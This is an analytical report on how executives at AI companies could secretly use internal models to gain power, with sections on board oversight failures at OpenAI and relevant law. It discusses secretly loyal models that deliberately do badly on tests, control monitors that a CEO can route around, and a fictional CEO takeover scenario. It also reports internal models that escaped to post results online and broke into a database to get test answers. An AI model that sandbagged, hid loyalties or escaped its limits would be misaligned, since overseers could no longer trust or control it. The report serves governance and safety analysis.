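### Replacing the people a takeover needs

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explains that people plotting a military coup therefore try to convince each soldier that all the others have already joined, which is why they seize radio stations. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been very rare in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law.

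Robots that replaced soldiers might not share their scruples. A head of state could openly demand robots that follow his or her orders, on the grounds that he or she commands the armed forces. A company executive would need a secret loyalty, trained into the robots' model and hidden from the army, because no army would knowingly buy weapons that answered to the supplier's boss. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that an executive could give a secret loyalty to the models that develop new AI, which could pass it on to their successors until one reached the military.

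An AI company's staff are a similar check on its chief executive. At present, an executive who wanted to tamper with a model would need engineers, who could refuse or tell someone. The board benefits without doing anything, because every employee is a possible informant. If AI systems took over the engineers' work, the board would lose those informants. Directors who knew about the change could compensate, perhaps by hiring their own reviewers. Otherwise, they would go on assuming that somebody would raise the alarm.

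### How access could narrow to a few leaders

If everyone could use AI, no one would gain much of an advantage from it, because different groups could keep each other in check. Forethought therefore looks at how access might narrow, first to a few companies and then to a few people inside them.

Rising costs could force companies to stop developing frontier models. One estimate in the study puts the cost of the largest training run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company whose AI could do AI research might also improve its models so fast that its rivals never catch up, and a government might merge the remaining companies into a single national project.

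The more dangerous a model is, the fewer of a company's employees are likely to have full access to it. Those limits may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access to be more productive or to reduce legal liability. As AI replaced researchers, fewer people would need access for their work, until perhaps only the leaders had it.

This is why Forethought names senior executives as the most significant insider threat and recommends security that holds against them. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting models from tampering, similarly says that executives "warrant particular scrutiny", because a sudden leap in capability could tempt them more than anything has before. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a forum essay, adds that leaders can bypass monitoring and will be among the last people in the company whose jobs AI takes over. Ordinary defences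 are not ready for this threat, since a chief executive starts with far more authority than a spy, and Delaney and colleagues report that even leading developers admit they cannot yet stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

A determined chief executive could order the removal of any security the company had installed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this, but they suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. Security would still stop these people if removing it took effort.

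The board could end an executive's exclusive access to a model by getting the same access itself, but it must know the model exists before it can ask. Forethought lists the board among the groups that should be able to use a company's best strategic AI on the same terms as its executives, or at least monitor how others use it.

### Why others might find out too late

In April 2025, companies had no duty to publish what their internal models could do, so leaders could have had much stronger AI than anyone outside realised. A secretly loyal model could also help hide its strength by deliberately doing badly on tests.

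The speed of AI makes this worse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. At the lower figure, it could do seven and a half years' worth in the three months between quarterly board meetings. A board that first learned of a chief executive's project from its next set of meeting papers might find the project already finished. Hadshar made a similar point about government in a 2026 interview summarised by Qureshi, saying that checks and balances evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds".

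Someone with the authority to act has to find out about undisclosed use early. Employees lack that authority, and regulators have it but see little of what happens inside the company. The board is the only body that is both close to the company and above its chief executive, so an executive who deceives the board removes the most direct check on their actions.

Even if all of this held, private access to a very capable AI might not be enough to take over a country. Davidson told AXRP that this case was "a lot less clear" than that of a president with a loyal robot army. He thinks a leader with exclusive access would mainly use it for advice on putting loyal AI into important institutions. Many steps would therefore remain between a chief executive's private conversations and a coup, and the plan could fail at any of them.

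### A chief executive with an unlogged model

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which the steps succeed. The story begins in July 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside. He wants the company's future models to be secretly loyal to him, but he lacks the technical skill to do this himself and is afraid to ask his engineers. He instead asks a helpful-only model that keeps no record of their conversations. The model agrees, a few submissive employees give him the extra access he needs, and the next generation of models is loyal to him.

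The government later creates a committee to oversee the company, but by then the AI advising the committee works for the chief executive. He ends up holding the real power behind a figurehead president without having to stage a coup.

Most of what goes wrong at OpenBrain is ordinary bad governance. The chief executive has more permissions than his job requires, and he can get others by asking employees whose careers depend on him. Those employees have nobody independent to check his explanation with. Automated monitors watch for suspicious activity, but the company set them up to catch spies and misbehaving AI, and they report to teams that he runs. Secrecy keeps these teams from sharing what they notice with each other. Better security might have helped, but management worried that it would slow the research.

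The board of directors plays no part in the story. If it had known about the unlogged model in July, it could have ended the plot then by asking why the chief executive needed the model. The directors could have asked this without knowing anything about training an AI.

The scenario rests on four assumptions: developers can give AI the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has, one company is far ahead, and its chief executive wants power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the first two are in tension. If nobody can reliably check an AI's goals, the chief executive cannot be sure that it is loyal to him rather than using him to take power for itself, which might deter a cautious person. Davidson was less reassured when AXRP's host raised a similar point, because a company might have much better tests than outsiders do, and a company already willing to release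 a model widely would have accepted most of the risk.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI does not take over by itself. Davidson's guess for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, whether by a company or a president, was about 10%, which he called "very made up". He based it on two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%, and wondered whether his figure should be higher. Some people who have studied the question take it seriously, but their estimates are too rough to support a more precise conclusion.

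### Harms that need no takeover

An executive can do a good deal of damage with a private model without wanting to seize power. The most likely harms seem to be improper share trading, hidden lobbying, surveillance, and an unfair advantage over the board. An executive could cause these harms without robot soldiers or AI that surpasses every expert, as long as they had a better tool than the people on the other side and nobody was watching. These harms are therefore much more likely than a coup, and existing models could already help with some of them.

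An executive might use an unreleased model to look for mispriced shares to trade. If the model works only from public documents, the executive is using company property for private gain. If it can also read the company's confidential information, such as a launch date or a customer's plans, the executive may be trading on inside information. A board that knew only about the trades could not tell which had happened.

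Lobbying is harder to judge because most of it is legal. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). AI billionaires spent over $29 million on a single congressional primary in New York, Gautam Mukunda wrote in a Bloomberg column that Investor.bg published in Bulgarian as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*. Nothing suggests that anyone used a secret model in either case. But a leader could use one to plan a campaign for rules that hurt competitors, or for a personal political cause, and the board might see only what it cost. Forethought warns that this kind of misuse can look innocent in any single conversation and become apparent only over many.

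An executive who wanted to read every message sent by thousands of employees used to need a large team, and someone on it might have objected or called a reporter. With a model, the executive could search the same messages for signs of disloyalty, or compile files on former employees and journalists, without involving anyone else. The most likely targets include the people who would otherwise warn the board.

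In a dispute with the board, the executive could have a model study each director's past votes, predict who might waver and draft the arguments most likely to persuade them. Directors could prepare their side with a public model, which would be enough if the executive's private model were only slightly better. Forethought proposes that a company's AI should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders, but a helpful-only model would not follow this rule.

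Davidson thinks it quite likely that AI company leaders will use their models to gain some extra influence, and gives Musk's changes to Grok's prompts as an example. He is much less certain that any would attempt something as extreme as a secret loyalty. In July 2025, users also found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* mentions this as an illustration, although xAI said the behaviour was unintended.

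Some critics think the dramatic scenarios crowd out harms like these. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war. She was criticizing the companies' public warnings, but her point applies here too. A board that thought only about coups might dismiss the subject as far-fetched and never ask whether its chief executive was reading the staff's messages.

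### Rivals, staff and soldiers

One reason to doubt the coup argument is that no AI company has stayed far ahead for long. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a very large model, 11 days after launching it, so outsiders could run it. Davidson agrees that competition helps, and told AXRP that even two independent companies would provide much of the protection. Each could test the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could use one company's AI to control a robot and the other's to shut it down.

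Competition would no longer provide this protection if one company got far ahead of its rivals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers such a lead more likely than not, because AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a huge one. The protection also depends on rivals knowing what they are competing with, and a company can keep its best model to itself. Competition does even less to prevent smaller harms, such as an executive spying on staff, because a rival having an excellent model would not expose them.

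One objection is that staff might notice and talk. AI company employees do talk to the press, as Mills's report for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), showed, and Davidson says that telling staff to keep quiet about a coup would backfire. But the Axios sources described models that many employees knew about. Far fewer people would see one executive's conversations with a model, and perhaps nobody would if the company kept no log. The objection is convincing today for any project that needs a team, but it will weaken as AI does more of the team's work.

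AI companies also have no soldiers. Mukunda compares them to the East India Company, which ruled much of India with a private army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's army. Davidson knew of no modern arms manufacturer that had attempted a coup. He attributes this to their need for soldiers to operate the weapons and to the number of separate suppliers.

Governments have shown that they can give AI companies orders. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that in June 2026 OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Mythos model for all users for two weeks.

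Davidson replies that autonomous weapons could one day remove the need for soldiers. But he concedes that an army would have hundreds of different AI systems, that its security staff would be looking for sabotage, and that secretly controlling all the systems might be impossible. For the next few years, the lack of physical force seems to be the best reason to think that a company coup would fail. It is less reassuring about slower ways of gaining power. Hadshar, speaking to 80,000 Hours, described a future in which elections continue but a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

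AI could give executives help that their wealth cannot buy. The supply of experts is limited, whereas a company could run millions of copies of a model. Hired experts also know what they are working on and can resign. Executives can already hire strategists, lawyers and lobbyists, but none of them has taken over a country. Hadshar (2025) observes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns even 1% of world GDP, which suggests that wealth on its own has not concentrated power that far. For lobbying or a boardroom fight, a wealthy executive can hire people to do nearly everything a model would, but cannot be certain that none of them will talk.

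### The risks of sharing more widely

Letting more people use the model is the natural remedy if exclusive access is the danger, but terrorists and hostile states could then use it too. Forethought recommends sharing strategic advice widely, giving hacking tools first to those who defend important systems, and limiting weapons research to several government bodies. It strongly opposes giving any one actor exclusive access to a dangerous capability.

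Anthropic tried something close to the second of these in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected technology and security companies a preview of Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software (Fortune, 2026). Partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum essay from May, called the limited release sensible and expected rivals to catch up. It also said that Mythos made one of Forethought's scenarios, the hacking of military AI, "feel more like a near-term threat than a speculative forecast". Its main criticism was that a private company alone had decided who could have the model and who could prepare against it.

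Another critique, *The coup that arrived early*, argues that Glasswing "doesn't dissolve the concentration risk", because a small coalition still controls the capability, whatever its intentions. A commenter on the May essay wanted a wider release, arguing that software flaws grow more valuable the longer they stay secret. The commenter also asked whether anyone at Anthropic would notice if an employee used Mythos to find such a flaw and then sold it.

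That question shows the limit of Glasswing as a check on executives. The partners know roughly what Mythos can do, so Anthropic's leaders could hardly hide its hacking ability. But the partners cannot see who inside Anthropic uses the model, or for what. Even when a company shares a model with outsiders, someone inside the company still has to monitor how people use it.

Measures against coups can also have drawbacks. In an online discussion of the Forethought study, one participant accepted that anyone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover should check that preventing the human one does not make the AI one more likely. The effect depends on the measure. More thorough audits of models would reduce both risks, while giving powerful models to many more organisations might not. Giving the board access to whatever the company's executives can use would add only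 a few users, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

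## Cases in which boards or safety reviewers were not told

The best evidence that an AI company's leaders withheld information from their board concerns OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. Former directors and executives testified about this period in May 2026, at the trial of Musk v. Altman in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI whose company xAI now competes with it, had sued Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's charitable mission. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, so they asked witnesses what he had told them and withheld.

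These incidents concern product releases and safety reviews, and none involves an executive using a model for private ends. They still show how directors learned what executives had not told them, and how hard it was to establish the facts afterwards.

### ChatGPT's release

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was on its board. She said in a 2024 podcast that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She repeated the claim under oath in 2026 and described it as part of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

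Two other former directors gave similar testimony. Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Tasha McCauley complained that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

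These witnesses presumably used "the board" to mean the outside directors. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were also directors, and would have known about the launch from their own work.

Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model OpenAI had already offered for about eight months. He also said he had talked to the board about release plans. OpenAI said it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to Fortune (2024).

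Both accounts could be true, since the directors may have discussed OpenAI's general plans without getting advance notice of this particular product. If Altman did not expect a research preview to become famous, he may not have thought it important enough to tell the board. That would make his silence more forgivable, but it would also show the risk of letting executives decide what is important enough to report. An executive could similarly misjudge the importance of their own use of an internal model.

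### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had created a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), separate from the board of directors, to review potentially risky models before users got them. Before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, Microsoft tested the model in India through Bing without the DSB's approval.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, described this test at the trial. She said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

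One outside director heard about the test from an employee, just after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports this, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal. It is not clear when Altman learned of the test. If he knew before the meeting, he missed an obvious opportunity to tell the directors. If he didn't, the failure was that OpenAI's partner had put an unreviewed model in front of the public and nobody had told OpenAI's chief executive.

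Toner's other complaint from this period is more serious. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Directors who believe that a review has taken place have less reason to ask for one than directors who were told nothing. But this kind of statement is easier to check than an omission, because a director can ask the committee for its written approvals.

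### Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, OpenAI was preparing a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No," as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (2026).

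Murati had checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who had joined as general counsel. She testified that the two men gave her different accounts. As a precaution, she had the DSB review the model anyway.

Murati's testimony is strong evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew it was, since he might have misunderstood the lawyers or relied on someone who had. She also said that Altman was not always honest with her, which makes an innocent mistake less likely in her view but doesn't rule it out.

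Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without DSB review, after Altman told the board that it needed none. Murati seems the better witness on whether the review took place, because she was describing something she had arranged herself. Sutskever, who included the episode in a memo to the outside directors, later said that he knew of it only second-hand and could not say whether the DSB had reviewed the model.

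David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, considered the worse version of events, in which Altman released the model without a review and falsely said that none was required. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depended on Musk's lawyers proving that Altman had acted this way.

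If Murati is right, the reviewers did their job, but only because one cautious executive was senior enough to question the chief executive and knew which lawyer to ask. A junior engineer whom Altman told that the lawyers had cleared a model might well have believed him. OpenAI could have avoided this risk by having the legal department send any exemption directly to the DSB in writing.

The directors learned of the Turbo dispute because other executives chose to tell them. Murati gave Sutskever screenshots, which he put in his 52-page memo. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, and later said that Altman would have found a way to make their discussions disappear if he had known about them. The directors dismissed Altman that November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

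### Altman's side

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026 and rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer pressed him on whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," according to DW.

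He also testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. Zilis supported him on a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. She had been uneasy about the proposal, but said that the board knew about those interests and that neither man voted on the deal.

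The evidence about the OpenAI Startup Fund is less favourable to Altman. Directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, although he said he did not benefit from it. He did not use a model privately in either case, but both show that the board could learn about some of an executive's interests in good time and about others only late.

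After Altman returned, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. According to OpenAI's account, which Fortune quoted, the review found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. This is evidence against the popular theory that the old directors had discovered a dangerous model. It doesn't contradict their stated reason, because the list doesn't include statements to the board.

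Some of Altman's critics still wanted him to run the company. Murati testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain his dismissal more fully. She feared that OpenAI would collapse without him. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave if he did not return, and the board reversed its decision within days. Sutskever later regretted his part in the dismissal and said that the directors were inexperienced and had rushed it.

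Several witnesses also had reasons to favour one side. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Murati and Sutskever have founded their own AI companies, and Toner and McCauley were defending their decision to fire Altman. Musk stood to benefit if the case damaged a competitor.

The jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge then dismissed the case, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Because the verdict rested on the time limit, the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled anyone.

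The outside directors probably had no proper notice of ChatGPT's launch, since three of them testified to this and Altman did not clearly deny it in his reply. It is much less certain that he deliberately deceived the board. The strongest evidence that he misled anyone comes from Murati, who was describing what he told her, not what he told the directors.

### Models that companies disclosed late

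AI companies have also used models and other AI systems for months before telling the public, though their boards may have known.

GPT-4 is the only one of these cases where some of what the board knew is public. For at least part of the six months before its release, the outside directors knew the model existed, because Altman discussed the three enhancements with them in winter 2022. They may not have known much about how it behaved. One outsider who tested GPT-4 before its release got the impression that the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards.

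Google took longer to disclose its use of AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that invents and improves algorithms. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it said Google had spent over a year using a method the agent had found to schedule work in its data centres. The method recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve had also helped speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on.

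Google chose when to announce this work and presented it as a success. There is no public account of when the directors of its parent company, Alphabet, heard about AlphaEvolve. A board should probably hear about a system that speeds up the training of its own successors, even if the first gains are small, though the directors might reasonably have treated better scheduling as routine engineering.

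The public learned about Anthropic's Claude Mythos by accident, about a month after internal use began. In late March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's web publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They included draft announcements that described the model as far ahead of any other AI in hacking ability.

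Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers and called it "a step change". The leaked drafts suggest that the company already planned to tell the public, so the leak probably only made the news public sooner. Public information does not show what Anthropic's directors knew before the leak.

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 concerned an unreleased model that had already misbehaved during internal use. The company had told the model to keep its test results private. Transformer reported that the model instead hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model, recorded examples of its misbehaviour, improved the safeguards and then returned it to internal use.

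The public heard about this at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, OpenAI publicised the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning the problem. A day after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that, in a separate incident, its models without guardrails had escaped and broken into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test.

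OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing a useful model when no law required it. One employee called the model "well loved" and took the decision as a good sign for safety. Many people at the company must have known that the model was gone. But neither the withdrawal nor the later announcement shows whether the directors, or the Safety and Security Committee, learned of the incident during those ten weeks. They should have, because a board needs to know when an internal model ignores an instruction and reaches the internet.

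### Unauthorised changes to Grok

In 2025, xAI insiders twice changed the standing instructions of the company's chatbot, Grok, apparently without permission. The first change, in February, added the instruction protecting Musk and Trump that users found in Grok 3. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had made the change without asking. The company removed the instruction.

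On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had bypassed the usual review. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

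xAI evidently kept some records, since it could say when the May change took place. It did not publicly name the person responsible. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this was an engineer acting alone or someone following an order, and there is no public account of what xAI's directors knew. If an engineer acted alone, it was an ordinary insider incident. If an executive ordered the change, the published explanation was badly misleading, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

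Grok is also a public product, so whoever made the change was altering what millions of users would read. Someone who wanted private help from a model would have no reason to do that. The episode is mainly evidence that an insider could get past a frontier company's review process.

### How close these cases come to undisclosed leadership use

No proven case of an executive secretly using a frontier model for personal ends has become public. Proof would have to show that the executive used the model, or ordered someone else to, and that the directors did not know. In the OpenAI cases, there is good evidence that directors lacked information, but no evidence of private use. In the other cases, even the claim that the board did not know is a guess.

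The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that private use has never happened. People noticed most of these incidents because they affected a public product or involved several colleagues. ChatGPT had a public launch, an employee knew about the test in India, Murati heard Altman's claim herself, and anyone could read Grok's answers. If an executive worked alone with an internal model, there might be nobody in a position to notice.

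Musk's lawyers had strong reason to look for damaging conduct by Altman, and they obtained internal messages and questioned his former colleagues under oath. Press accounts of the trial report no allegation that he secretly used a model for himself. This is some evidence that he did not do so during the period the lawyers examined, although messages between colleagues would not necessarily reveal what an executive had typed into a model.

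The table grades each case against the definition of undisclosed leadership use.

| Case | Use by executives or on their orders | What the board knew | Match with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, 2022 | A product launch, not private use | Outside directors say they had no notice; Altman disputes Toner's account | Partial: the board probably lacked information it needed |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | None alleged; the dispute was about approvals | Toner says Altman gave the board false information | Partial, if her account is right |
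| GPT-4 test in India, before March 2023 | Microsoft ran the test | A director learned of it from an employee | Partial: late information, but no known use by OpenAI's leaders |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | None alleged; the dispute was about a safety review | Accounts conflict on the review; other executives alerted the directors | Weak: the clearest evidence concerns what Altman told Murati |
| GPT-4 inside OpenAI, before March 2023 | Ordinary company work | Directors knew that the model existed | None shown |
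| AlphaEvolve, before May 2025 | Ordinary company work | Unknown | None shown |
| Claude Mythos, February to March 2026 | Ordinary company work | Unknown | None shown |
| OpenAI's withdrawn model, disclosed July 2026 | Ordinary company work | Unknown | None shown, though the board needed to know about the incident |
| Changes to Grok, 2025 | xAI blamed an employee in February and named nobody in May | Unknown | None shown; it would be closer if an executive had ordered a change |

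## What the law requires executives to disclose

Suppose the chief executive of a large American AI company uses an unreleased helpful-only model for three months without telling any director. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law written for this situation, but three areas of law come close to covering it. Company law governs what executives owe the board, securities law governs what a listed company tells investors, and AI law governs what developers tell governments.

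### The duty of oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets the duties of their directors and officers, even though most of them work in California. One is the duty of oversight, which Delaware's courts developed mainly through shareholder lawsuits.

In 1996, the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings them the information they need. The case concerned Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over claims that it had rewarded doctors for sending it patients. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. The judge wrote that directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, and that such a claim is possibly the hardest in company law to win. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that a board can breach the duty either by having no reporting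 system or by knowingly ignoring what its system reports.

In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this to the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings of contamination for years. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule about what managers had to report. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court found this inadequate because food safety was "mission critical" to the company, and let the lawsuit continue.

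Model safety is arguably as important to an AI company as clean ice cream is to Blue Bell. If a court agreed, the board would need a regular source of information about dangerous internal models, rather than waiting for executives to raise the subject.

In January 2023, the Court of Chancery became the first Delaware court to clearly apply the duty of oversight to officers, in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The court ruled that officers must gather information about their own part of the business and report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. At an AI company, a head of security who found the chief executive using an unlogged helpful-only model might therefore have to tell the directors, because reporting it only to the chief executive would achieve nothing.

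The shareholders also accused Fairhurst of harassing employees himself. The court treated the alleged harassment as disloyalty to the company, separate from any failure to oversee others. The same distinction applies to a chief executive who misuses a model.

### Whether secret use would breach it

What the law requires a chief executive to disclose depends mostly on what they used the model for. An executive who used it for ordinary company work and broke no company rule has probably breached no duty. The board would still need to know about an unlogged helpful-only model, so the law requires less disclosure here than good practice does.

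Executives must tell directors facts that matter to a decision the board is making, especially when the executives have a personal interest in it. In 2020, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against John Haley, who had negotiated a merger as chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson. Shareholders said he had not told his board about a proposal to pay him far more at the merged company. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who used a secret AI model to plan a merger would have to disclose any personal stake in the deal, but perhaps not the model.

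If the executive used the model to trade shares or help their own business, the company could sue over the misuse of its property or confidential information. That claim would be stronger than an oversight claim because it would not require proving anything about the company's reporting systems.

Oversight claims rarely succeed, partly because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Delaware's courts find bad faith more readily when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a business risk. After hackers used updates from the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers, shareholders sued, saying the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because the directors had not knowingly let the company break the law and had a reporting system, though a poor one. An AI company's board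 would probably pass this test too if it had a safety committee, even one that had never asked about executives' use of models.

Procedure is another obstacle. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request fairly. Directors who knew nothing about the executive's use look impartial because they have little to fear from a lawsuit over it. An executive who hides the use well therefore makes it harder for shareholders to sue without the board's consent. The McDonald's case failed at this stage. Within weeks of its ruling on officers, the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the harassment, and as a result it dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too.

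Shareholders can demand company records before they sue, but since Delaware changed its law in 2025, they mostly get formal records, such as minutes and papers given to the board. Those records wouldn't show AI use that the board never heard about. Directors have a wider right to inspect the company's records, but they need some reason to look.

### What securities law adds

Companies that list their shares in the United States, which now include Anthropic as well as Google's parent, Alphabet, have further duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year, though a newly listed company can leave the assessment out of its first annual report.

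These controls concern financial reporting, so they cover unauthorised use of the company's assets only when that use "could have a material effect on the financial statements". Three months of one person's conversations with a model would cost a frontier company far too little to have such an effect.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, once tried to apply a related rule on accounting controls more broadly, arguing that SolarWinds had failed to control access to important assets, including its source code. A federal judge rejected this argument in 2024 because the rule concerned financial accounting, and the SEC dropped the rest of the case the next year. A similar argument about access to a model's weights would probably fail.

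In one situation, Sarbanes-Oxley comes close to making executives report themselves. The chief executive and chief financial officer must tell the outside auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers with a significant role in the financial controls. A chief executive has such a role, but most secret uses of a model would not be fraud.

The rules on executive perks may be more useful. Listed companies must disclose top executives' personal benefits, such as private trips on the company jet, once they total $10,000 in a year. Computing time for a personal project could count, and an executive who ran many agents for weeks could exceed $10,000. Companies must also disclose transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, which could include supplying a model to the executive's own start-up. But companies learn about such benefits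 largely from questionnaires that the executives fill in themselves.

### The state AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely and dropped a requirement for yearly audits. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also largely follows California's law but requires audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

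All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Later training counts towards the total, so a helpful-only version of a covered model is covered too. However, because the definition depends on computing operations rather than capability, a developer that trained a very strong model efficiently enough could stay outside these laws.

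Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The California law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the framework to describe how the company reviews risks before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same words.

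Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they make of this internal risk, normally every three months. The laws differ mainly in their dates, recipients and penalties.

| State | Takes effect | Who receives the summaries | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
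| New York | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the company, not the executive, pays them. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

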